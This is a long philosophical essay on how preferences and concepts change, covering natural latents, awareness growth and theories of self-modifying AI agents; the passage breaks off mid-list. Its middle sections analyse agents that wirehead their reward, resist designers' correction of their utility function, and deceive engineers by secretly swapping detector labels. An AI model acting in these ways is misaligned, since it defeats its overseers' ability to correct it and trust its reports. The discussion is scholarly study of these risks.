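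In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published what they took to be a proof of the conjecture, in which the errors grow by a factor of at most about nine. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they tried to improve this figure and, after about 20 hours of work, found a fatal flaw in the proof. A new proof that a computer can check line by line followed in August 2026. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one, and others soon reduced the factor to 96.

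The size of the factor matters in practice. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that the deterministic errors add up to less than 1.8 bits. This guarantee is almost worthless, since a yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit. With a factor of 96, the deterministic errors add up to less than 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2. The main theorem of *Natural Latents* doesn't depend on this factor, because it applies directly to deterministic latents.

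### Whether valued things are natural latents

The theorem gives no reason to think that most of what people value meets its conditions. The metal an object is made of meets them because every part of the object contains evidence of it, but a painting's authenticity does not if a perfect forgery would look and behave the same way. The pointers problem is hardest for things that no observation settles, such as the happiness of the friend who went missing, and the redundancy condition appears to exclude these.

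I think an "observable" need not be anything a person actually sees. Wentworth and Lorell count the detailed state of a portion of gas as one, though nobody measures it. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ can be any two parts of the world, the friend's happiness might be evident in several parts of her brain, whether or not anyone ever looks. This broader notion of an observable lets the theorem cover more concepts but fewer changes of mind, because the requirement of agreement is harder to meet. Both models would have to assign the same probabilities to states of those parts of the brain, and someone who thinks that feelings belong to an immaterial soul may have a different view about such states, or none.

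Wentworth and Lorell also argue that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. They note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already identified most of the things a word could plausibly refer to. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the dependence between two observables, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to use it. This evidence makes it plausible that people share many concepts with one another and with some machines. It is weaker for a mind that someone has deliberately altered, because an engineer who swaps a detector's labels isn't trying to make the agent more efficient.

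*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the literature on natural latents for relying on an unsatisfactory list of examples and being vague about how the mathematics applies to different kinds of concept. The criticism seems fair, since *Natural Latents* discusses gases, coins, dice and the colour of a bicycle but doesn't work through any moral or social concept. A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which Abram Demski introduces in *Condensation* (2025), also tries to explain how an agent should choose its latent variables, and gives its own conditions under which two agents will use the same ones. It too would leave open whether a particular valued concept meets them.

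Aggression is a doubtful case. Two people might agree about how often one person will hit, snub or avoid looking at another, and about what usually happens afterwards, but disagree about whether a snub is aggression. If they can make all their predictions from the separate facts about hitting, snubbing and looking away, neither needs a variable that marks where aggression begins. So if persuasion changes which of these acts a woman counts as aggression, her predictions may stay the same, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that her new concept retains the distinction she used to care about.

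## What ideal rational agents do about changes to their own preferences

An agent can translate a preference to repair the damage done by a change of mind, but sometimes it could have avoided the damage. If a woman who hates aggression knows that a friend will persuade her to count more things as aggression, she can decide whether to see the friend. An ideal rational agent makes this decision like any other, by working out which choice best satisfies its preferences. Under the usual theories, it should use the preferences it has now. These theories also assume that what those preferences are about is already settled.

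### A change of mind as one more outcome

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. For example, Nora's walk assigns "a walk with tea" to the states in which the café has tea and "a walk without tea" to the rest. The theorist lists the states and consequences before the agent ranks anything, and the lists never change. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions instead of acts, but the theorist also fixes the collection of propositions in advance.

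Both theories therefore treat a change of mind as one more thing to rank. Suppose someone offers to alter Nora's concept of tea so that it stands for camomile, which the café always has. If she declines, the walk is worth 2 to her, since she has a 40 per cent chance of tea. If she accepts, she will go to the café and contentedly drink camomile. She currently ranks that as a walk without tea, worth −10, so she declines. The calculation doesn't include the value of 20 that her later self would give the same walk.

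She might accept if she cared about things besides tea. If enjoying her drink, whatever it is, adds 15 to the value of a walk without tea, then the walk with an altered mind is worth 5, and she should take the offer. An ideal agent can agree to a change in its mind as long as it prefers the results by its present ranking.

Savage's theory has some trouble describing this choice. It assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, so the theorist has to include Nora's altered mind in the consequence, as in "drinks camomile with an altered concept of tea". But the theory also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including one that gives Nora that consequence in states where nobody has altered her concept. Nobody could perform such an act, so it is hard to see what preferring it would amount to. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because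 it doesn't build acts out of arbitrary combinations of states and consequences.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A fixed list of possibilities suits an agent that has already thought of everything. Real agents sometimes think of a possibility that had never occurred to them, which philosophers and economists call awareness growth. At least in the standard models, this differs from learning because it adds possibilities rather than ruling them out.

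The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013. When an agent learns something by Bayes's rule, it drops some possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Karni and Vierø's agent keeps the ratios while it adds possibilities, so they call the rule "reverse Bayesianism". For any two events *A* and *B* that the agent had already considered and thought possible:

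new *P*(*A*) ÷ new *P*(*B*) = old *P*(*A*) ÷ old *P*(*B*)

Nora thinks it 40 per cent likely that the café has tea and 60 per cent likely that it has run out. Then it occurs to her that the café may have closed for good. If she gives this a probability of 10 per cent, the rule reduces the other two to 36 and 54 per cent, which are still in the ratio of 2 to 3.

The rule does not cover values, so Karni and Vierø separately assume that the agent still ranks gambles between familiar outcomes exactly as before. This is reasonable when the new possibility is unrelated to the old ones. But it requires that the familiar outcomes are still the same outcomes to the agent, which is doubtful when the new possibility divides an old one into parts.

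In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a familiar proposition can change when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. Suppose Nora values a cup of tea at 20, then realizes that the tea might contain a dangerous pesticide. If she thinks this 5 per cent likely and values contaminated tea at −80, a cup of tea is now worth 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−80) = 15. She still values the cases she had already considered as she did before. But the proposition "I drink a cup of tea" now includes a case it used to leave out, so one could say either that her preference for tea has weakened or that "a cup of tea" used to mean a safe one.

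The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a similar ambiguity in the rule for probabilities. In her example, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to him that another tenant might live there. If he gives a 20 per cent probability to this tenant being the singer, the rule seems to leave 40 per cent each for Bob and the landlord. But he also used to think the singer was equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord, and those probabilities are now 60 and 40 per cent. He can keep both old ratios only if he is certain that the other tenant isn't singing.

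The guest used to treat "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as the same possibility, and his old opinions don't determine which of the two new possibilities is its successor. If he had hoped that the singer was a tenant, because the landlord dislikes visitors, his hope would have the same two possible successors. Anyone who applies the rule must therefore already have decided what the old attitudes were about, including a defender who says that it applies to "Bob is singing" and not to "a tenant is singing".

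Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also be a reason to change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which he hadn't considered. An affair should now seem less likely to him relative to friendship, because friendship can explain what he saw, but under the rule the ratio would stay the same.

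This objection seems decisive against the rule as a general requirement, but the rule may still hold when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old comparison. The same goes for Karni and Vierø's assumption about values. A woman who becomes aware that factory farms exist may reasonably rank a cheap breakfast lower than she did before, even though she had eaten and ranked them for years.

Rules for awareness growth also cover only the addition of possibilities. They give no guidance to an agent that loses the distinction between copper and brass and so has fewer possibilities to consider, or to one whose engineers replace its whole ontology, which may leave it with none of the old possibilities.

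### A preference that is fixed but partly unknown

Vladimir Nesov, who proposed syntactic preference, thought that a rational agent has one fixed preference and gradually finds out what it implies by reflecting. He thought it was a mistake to describe this as modifying the preference. Similarly, a mathematician may need a proof to find out whether a statement is true, but the proof doesn't change the statement.

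Nesov compared this to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Its code completely determines whether it stops, but nobody knows whether it does, and someone could run it for a thousand years without changing it or finding out. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method answers this question for every program. Similarly, he said, an agent can have a completely specified and unchanging preference and never be able to know everything about it.

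*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the simple case of an agent that wants one thing if an unproved conjecture about prime numbers is false and another if it is true. When the agent proves the conjecture, it will start to pursue something different, but it does not need to change its utility function. The only reason to change it would be to save memory by deleting the half that no longer matters.

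Another participant in Nesov's discussion replied that this picture suits designed agents better than people. An agent whose preferences are separate from its memory and planning could test a proposed change to those preferences without simulating its whole mind. Its preference system might even be simple enough to avoid the halting problem. In people, preferences and the rest of the mind influence each other. Someone revising her moral views in a philosophical discussion may reach a different conclusion because she is hungry or tired, and may not notice this. The participant suggested that people should talk of modifying their minds rather than their preferences, since they can hardly keep the rest of the mind out of the process.

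Nesov partly agreed. He thought that a perfectly rational agent with preferences as rich as a person's was probably impossible, but that people still need the concept of such a preference as something to work towards. He said the concept applies to a process of working out what the preference is, and he rejected the idea that a preference is either complete at the start or just whatever an agent happens to pursue.

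The reply makes it harder to apply the claim that a person has a fixed preference, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a tangled program can still determine an answer. If hunger can affect where a person's reflection ends up, she may reach different conclusions depending on when she last ate, and someone has to say which of them her preference implied all along. This difficulty hardly arises in a designed agent with a separate list of utilities. But the list may consist of labels such as A and B, in which case the agent's uncertainty about its preference may include what A stands for.

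### Goals about perceptions

A designer who builds an agent with a separate utility function has to decide what the function takes as its input. The simplest choice is the agent's perceptions, since the agent always has access to them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) illustrate a possible consequence with a delusion box, a device that runs a program on the agent's observations before they reach its senses. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and any program for the box, so it can make itself observe whatever it likes.

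Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents would use the box:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that its goal has been reached | Displays the observations that count as reaching it |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Displays a predictable sequence |
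| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it constantly |

The agents need not be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least *P*. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), because the best it can hope for in a world with no box is 1. The first figure is larger when

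*P* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If its average reward is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist, if not sooner. The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value it places on success. For example, if it could reach its goal in 10 steps but the box could display success in 5, it will use the box once it thinks the box is more than 1/32 likely to exist.

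The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns little from the output of a box whose program it wrote. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment, only in some inner value. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, though unlike most drug users, it can still reason and receives the rest of its observations.

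Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose own code the environment can read and rewrite. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has set its reward to the maximum, only damage to its code can lower the reward. They argue that, in a simple case, the best version of this agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

The box doesn't change the content of any of these preferences. The reinforcement-learning agent wants a high reward signal both before and after it finds the box. Miller and colleagues interpret a similar case this way. They imagine an agent with an internal meter meant to measure its progress towards some goal. If the agent turns up the meter by hand, they say, its designers were wrong about its goal, which was a high reading all along. This seems right for an agent that would have chosen the meter over the supposed goal from the beginning, but it would be premature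 for one that had declined to touch the meter for years and began only after someone edited its program.

### Goals about a learned model

In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. The agent infers a model from its whole history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. If such a copper agent programs the delusion box to show it a hundred copper objects, it knows that it wrote the program. Its model still contains six copper objects, so the display adds no utility. The agent also has a reason to avoid the box, because false observations would make its model worse and its search for copper harder.

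The designer can't write this utility function in terms of the finished model, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Instead she supplies a description, and the agent looks for a match in the model. Hibbard acknowledged that the description depends on assumptions about the world, so the method can't work in every possible environment. He expected it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world.

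Such an agent changes its ontology routinely, and each time it has to match the description to its new model, as de Blanc's maps do for a utility function defined in an old ontology. The description determines what the preference is about. If the description is "whatever reflects light like this sample", the suppliers' alloy may match it as well as copper does. If it is "whatever has the same atomic structure as this sample", only copper matches, even if the agent needs a century to discover atoms. So Hibbard's proposal gives an agent a reason not to deceive itself about the world, but the designer still has to choose the right description.

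### A model of agents that can change their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. At each step *t*, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function *u*ₜ₊₁ that it will use at the next step. It then receives a percept, which is whatever it perceives at that step. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay.

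An agent that wants to keep its goal chooses *u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ. Agents in the model can make any change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents could do. Everitt and colleagues think this is harmless, because if an agent with that much freedom doesn't want to misuse it, weaker agents will have fewer opportunities to do so.

They distinguish three ways to calculate the value of a choice. Let *h* be the history up to and including the present step.

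hedonistic: *u*ₜ₊₁(*h*) + γ × (value of what follows, by the utility functions the agent will have then)

ignorant: *u*ₜ(*h*) + γ × (value of what follows, by *u*ₜ, if the agent keeps its present policy)

realistic: *u*ₜ(*h*) + γ × (value of what follows, by *u*ₜ, given the policy that the agent will really have)

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge it by the goals they have now, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a change of goal would change its behaviour.

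Everitt and colleagues prove that the best policy for a hedonistic agent is to switch to a utility function that gives 1 to every history. Its total discounted utility is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is the most that any agent can get. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10. In their example, a designer wants an agent to play chess through a text interface, but a bug in the interface lets the agent change its own utility function. The agent sets its utility to 1 forever, and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes it back.

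An ignorant agent assumes that it will carry on as before even if it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to changes to its own preferences. It gives the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in a self-modification. It doesn't seek to change its goal, but it may do so or damage its own circuits by accident.

For realistic agents, the theorem is that every policy they adopt will serve the original utility function *u*₁ as well as the original policy would have. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse than the old one, by *u*₁, after at least one possible percept. Because the model assumes that the agent gives every percept a probability above 0, the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, and an agent that acts optimally won't adopt it. The policy it does adopt is optimal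 by *u*₁, so the same argument applies at the next step. A realistic chess player would foresee that it would stop trying to win if every history had a utility of 1, so it would leave the bug alone.

Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, since an indifferent agent might happen not to modify itself. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. It allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent calculate faster. It applies only to situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a new policy might still behave badly in a situation that will never arise.

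The theorem supports the claim that rational agents keep their goals less strongly than it might seem to. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by *u*₁, and admit that this makes it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The result shows what follows if an agent judges the future by its present goal, but not whether the agent must judge it that way.

Keeping a goal can also be a fault. If the designers made a mistake in *u*₁, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function changes as it learns what people value, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. Nesov's agent wouldn't want to stop learning, because in his view learning reveals its utility function without changing it. Armstrong tries to build that kind of learner by requiring that an agent be unable to influence its values in a predictable direction.

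### The swapped detector in the model

The copper agent's choice between 6 copper objects and 10 brass ones can illustrate the three calculations. Suppose an engineer first offers to swap its detector's labels. If it accepts, it will label the brass A and take the larger box. (The utilities in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so strictly these should be a tenth as large.)

| Agent | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Decision |
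|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Decline |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Accept |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |

The realistic agent judges the edit by the current content of "A". It foresees that it will end up with ten pieces of brass, which it values at 0. The hedonistic agent judges the edit by the labels it will use afterwards. The ignorant agent expects to take the copper whether or not the engineer makes the swap.

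These figures assume that the detector is part of the agent's utility function. The percepts are then the raw signals from each object, and the utility function labels each signal and then looks up the label's value. Swapping the labels changes the value of each signal, just as swapping the values of A and B would, so in the model, either edit replaces one utility function with another.

A theorist could also put the detector outside the agent, so that the percepts are the labels themselves. The utility function still gives 1 for every A, and the swap changes only which percepts the agent receives. A realistic agent then accepts the engineer's offer, because it would receive 10 percepts of A instead of 6. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar limit in the chess case. Their theorem shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but it might still alter the chess program to report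 wins that never happened.

So the same edit is either a change of goal that the agent resists or a change in the world that it welcomes, depending on where the theorist draws the agent's boundary. Neither description fits the third kind of intervention, which changes the utility function's content but not the function itself. The model can't represent this because its utility functions apply to histories of actions and percepts, and the theorist decides in advance what counts as the same history. In the alloy case, the model shows no change because the agent's percepts stay the same.

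The model is still useful for decisions about content. A realistic agent that wants copper only needs to predict that its altered self will collect brass. It doesn't need to know whether that self will want brass at once, after years of use, or never. Theories of content disagree about when the content of a preference changes, but they can agree about which box the altered agent will take. The agent does need to know the content of its current preference. If it isn't sure whether it wants copper or whatever its detector labels A, it can't be sure whether the swap would be a disaster or a gain.

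### Agents that gain by changing their goals

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still have a reason to give up that goal. Miller and colleagues describe a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot an agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different utility function. If the agent complies, the outcome is better as measured by its old utility function.

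This can seem impossible. If an agent could do better by its old goal with some new pattern of behaviour, it could apparently just adopt the behaviour and keep the goal. Miller and colleagues answer that changing the goal is sometimes part of the behaviour, because somebody is watching for it. They give three conditions that should hold in most such cases:

- The agent expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes.
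- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Promises are an everyday example. An agent offers Alice a reward for cooperating. Once she has cooperated, the agent has nothing to gain by paying, and Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't cooperate. If the agent could visibly make itself hate breaking its word, Alice would believe the offer and both would benefit. Changing its preferences could also help an agent in negotiation. If two parties must agree on how to divide $100, and one is known to find anything under $80 unbearable, the other will probably give way. But if both had this preference, they would both get nothing.

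In one curious case, an agent that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies. It changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it great distress, and makes sure its enemies know. They make green paperclips to torment it, so the world contains more paperclips, as the agent originally wanted.

These cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's percepts don't depend on its utility function, so nobody in their model can respond to a change of goal. Miller and colleagues drop that assumption and keep the realistic way of calculating. Suppose some engineers who need brass can read the copper agent's program and will scrap the agent unless it changes to value both metals equally. If it agrees, they will keep it running, and it will collect 4 copper objects and some brass. By its present utility function, changing is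 worth 4 and refusing is worth 0.

The agent would do even better by deceiving them, but Miller and colleagues expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. A change of content would be a good way to cheat. Suppose the engineers want the agent to collect only brass, and check only its list of utilities. The agent could show them a list that gives 1 to B and 0 to A, but secretly swap its detector's labels too. The two swaps cancel out, so it goes on collecting copper. To catch it, the engineers would have to examine the detector or watch which objects it picks up.

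A series of changes can end badly even if the agent has a good reason for each. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker that form an alliance by both changing their goals to value the two products equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they would all make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip-maker now works to rid the universe of paperclips. Toby Ord's question has the same structure: it concerns a person whose second outlook approves of her third, though her first does not.

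The paperclip-maker could have protected itself by attaching a condition to the first change that ruled out any further change unless the result was better by its original goal. But that condition would make it a less reliable ally. A partner who cares about thumbtacks wants the new goal to last, so the agent has to give up some control over its later goals to gain a partner's trust.

### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

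Omohundro argued that almost any rational agent will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro's claim is meant to hold whatever an agent's goals are, so it must follow from means-rationality alone. They argue that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal by the time it goes unachieved, and so does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

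In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She no longer has the goal by then, and nobody offered her cake on Monday while she still had it.

A common account of means-rationality may seem to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the wide-scope interpretation, on which rationality forbids having an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending the means. A person can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. The encyclopedia mentions the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two, but dropping the end still complies.

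In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and pressing the button is a necessary means to that.

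Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack something it needs for its goal. But they make an exception when what it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail to achieve a goal it still has. The critic answers that an agent is irrational because it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, not because it fails to achieve the goal.

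The critic seems right about this. A painter who does everything she can but loses the wall to an earthquake has failed without being irrational, whereas one who never buys paint is irrational even if a neighbour happens to paint the wall for her. Marian is also irrational on the wide-scope account, because at the moment of decision she has the end, believes the button is necessary, and doesn't intend to press it. She could comply by dropping the end at that moment, but in the example she loses it only later. Southan and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for a goal that lapses than for one that an agent gives up by a deliberate act, such as an edit to its program, because the agent still has the goal when it decides to act.

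Another commenter put the disagreement in the terms of the 2016 model. Suppose that Ronya wants to minimise the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. If she keeps the goal the number is 0, and if she abandons it the number is 1, so she should keep it. Southan replied that the number is 0 in both cases, because if she abandons the goal, on Tuesday she fails by "the goal" but not by "her goal". The commenter took this to mean that she judges the future by the goals she will have then, which would make her a hedonistic agent with a reason to adopt the easiest goal available. Southan denied this, saying that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything and that he was claiming only that it doesn't dissatisfy anything.

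If Ronya counts only failures, and counts each by the goal she has at the time, keeping the goal and abandoning it are equally good. But this calculation requires her to treat Tuesday's cake as unimportant on Monday, while she still has the goal of eating it. Seth Herd, also in the discussion, suspected that Southan and colleagues meant a goal without a desire, and doubted that people would ordinarily call that a goal. Others compared a real goal to Gandhi's concern to avoid murder, which would lead him to refuse a pill that made him a murderer. Southan accepted that artificial agents might have goals of that kind and would then preserve them, but he regarded this as an additional assumption about the agents, and Omohundro's claim was supposed to hold without additional assumptions.

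He also said that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that he was not predicting what agents will do. These qualifications narrow the dispute. An ideal agent, whether Savage's, Jeffrey's or the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues (2016), ranks whole futures by its present preferences, so it will normally protect those preferences. Southan and colleagues can accept this and say that the theorists built the result into their definition of an ideal agent. That seems true, and it fits Everitt and colleagues' remark that part of their result is nearly tautological.

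Southan and colleagues' argument also applies less well to changes of content than to changes of ranking, because it requires the agent to have lost the old goal by the time it fails to achieve it. If an engineer swaps the copper agent's utilities, the agent no longer wants copper when it ends up with ten pieces of brass. If the engineer swaps its detector's labels instead, then on a causal-history account the agent still wants copper when it takes the brass, and perhaps for years afterwards. It fails to achieve a goal it still has, so agreeing to the swap would be irrational even by their standard.

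## Idealising a person as a change to the mind

An ideal rational agent normally protects its current preferences, but some theories of what is good for a person imagine altering her mind so that she knows more and reasons better. They define her good, or what she really wants, by what this improved version of her would want. Nobody has to carry out the change, but the theories depend on what it would do to her. If it would redirect her preferences as well as correct her mistakes, the improved version's wishes might have little to do with what she originally cared about.

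The approach is attractive because information often improves what people want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison instead of water, and would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would also be less tempted to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less. These are derived changes, since he presumably wanted water, punishment for the accused and a reasonable income all along. The best-known procedures for improving a person also allow facts to change what she wants for its own sake.

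### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) describes this process in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the information that would have a specific effect on his desires, drawing on the science of his day, publicly available evidence and the principles of logic. Brandt called this "value-free reflection" because it uses only facts and logic.

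Suppose a woman has avoided all dogs since a terrier bit her as a child. Every day she pictures gentle dogs and reminds herself that most dogs never bite anyone, and after some months she no longer minds them. She knew this at the start, so her beliefs have hardly changed, but the repetition has changed her preference ranking. In this respect, the procedure resembles the medicine that made tea taste foul to Nora, although the procedure works through true thoughts.

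*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. His procedure weakens associations from childhood by training people to notice differences, so it separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. To keep the procedure realistic, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. The chapter replies that what would happen is still hypothetical. This reply seems weak, since a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that might conceivably break. But Brandt's restriction oddly implies that the woman's fear would count as rational if it were so deep that no amount of repetition could weaken it.

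It is unclear whether the woman's aversion is about the same thing throughout. Her fear spread from one terrier to every dog, and the training taught her to tell dangerous dogs from gentle ones again. If content depends on function, and the fear's function was to keep her from being bitten, it was always about dangerous dogs and the training corrected an error. On an internal-role account, the fear was about dogs in general and the training narrowed it to dangerous ones.

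What an idealised person wants also depends on which facts they are given. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton require full or perfect information. A patient in 1750 might still have wanted bloodletting after Brandt's procedure, but presumably not after Sidgwick's or Railton's.

### Railton's informed adviser

Full information creates a new difficulty, because acquiring it may change what a person needs. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self wants to tackle a hard problem, but that desire has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

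Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by treating the improved person as an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton calls the improved person A+ and asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that this procedure identifies.

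In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, knows this and would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids would still serve Lonnie's wish to settle his stomach. They wouldn't give him the familiarity he also wanted, but Railton says they would help with his homesickness by making him feel better.

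Railton admits that the change may "perturb his psychology" and so alter the interests that the procedure is meant to measure. A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A. Railton compares this to measuring people's preferences by asking about them, which can also affect them. He adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because of the adviser's wishes, which those facts also explain. This reply is convincing for dehydration but less helpful when Lonnie's own aims conflict, because the adviser then has to decide which of them matters more.

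Shemmer asks what standards the adviser should use for such decisions. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that wish serves John and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the original person, we would suspect him of wanting that person to suffer. Theorists could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means caring about someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is supposed to define.

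### Whether an informed desire is more truly for its object

The philosopher David Enoch questions why a theorist who bases a person's good on her desires should improve those desires. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to check her watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and she would have no reason to check. Likewise, if desires make things good, it is unclear what mistake improving them is meant to correct.

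Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the improvement corrects a person's picture of her options. Someone trying to find out which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours to taste each one accurately, without assuming that there is a flavour she ought to like. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is for the option as she imagines it. Sobel says that informed desires are, in a sense, "more genuinely for their object".

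This sounds like a claim about content, but Sobel accepts that a misinformed desire for X can still be a desire for X. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. The man she wants to marry is the real one, with all his faults. If she lost the desire on learning the truth, that wouldn't show she had wanted to marry someone else.

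Whether her fundamental preference survives the information depends on why she wanted to marry him. If she fundamentally wanted a happy marriage, she still wants one, and now knows that she won't have it with him. If she wanted marriage to him for its own sake, she has lost a fundamental preference. Sobel explains why we might give the new preference more authority, but that doesn't make it a clearer form of the old one.

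### Why one mind might not be able to compare every life

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices that would make us different people, such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. She raises two objections to full information accounts, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review.

One objection to idealising a person is that she may not care what her idealised adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser must feel sympathy for them. If the woman lacks that sympathy, she has no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order it because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. This objection assumes that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. Sarch (2010) argues against a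 version of this assumption, on which the person must at least be capable of caring about the thing. That argument may help a theory of what is good for her, but it doesn't help a theory of what she already wants.

Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's sympathy connects with something she cares about. If she has no such ideal, the adviser has acquired a concern she lacks.

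Rosati's other objection is that the adviser couldn't exist. It has these steps:

1. The adviser must fully appreciate every life that the person could lead.
2. A life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of determined obtuseness can each be appreciated only by someone with the right sensibilities.
3. Living either life would develop some of these sensibilities and suppress others.
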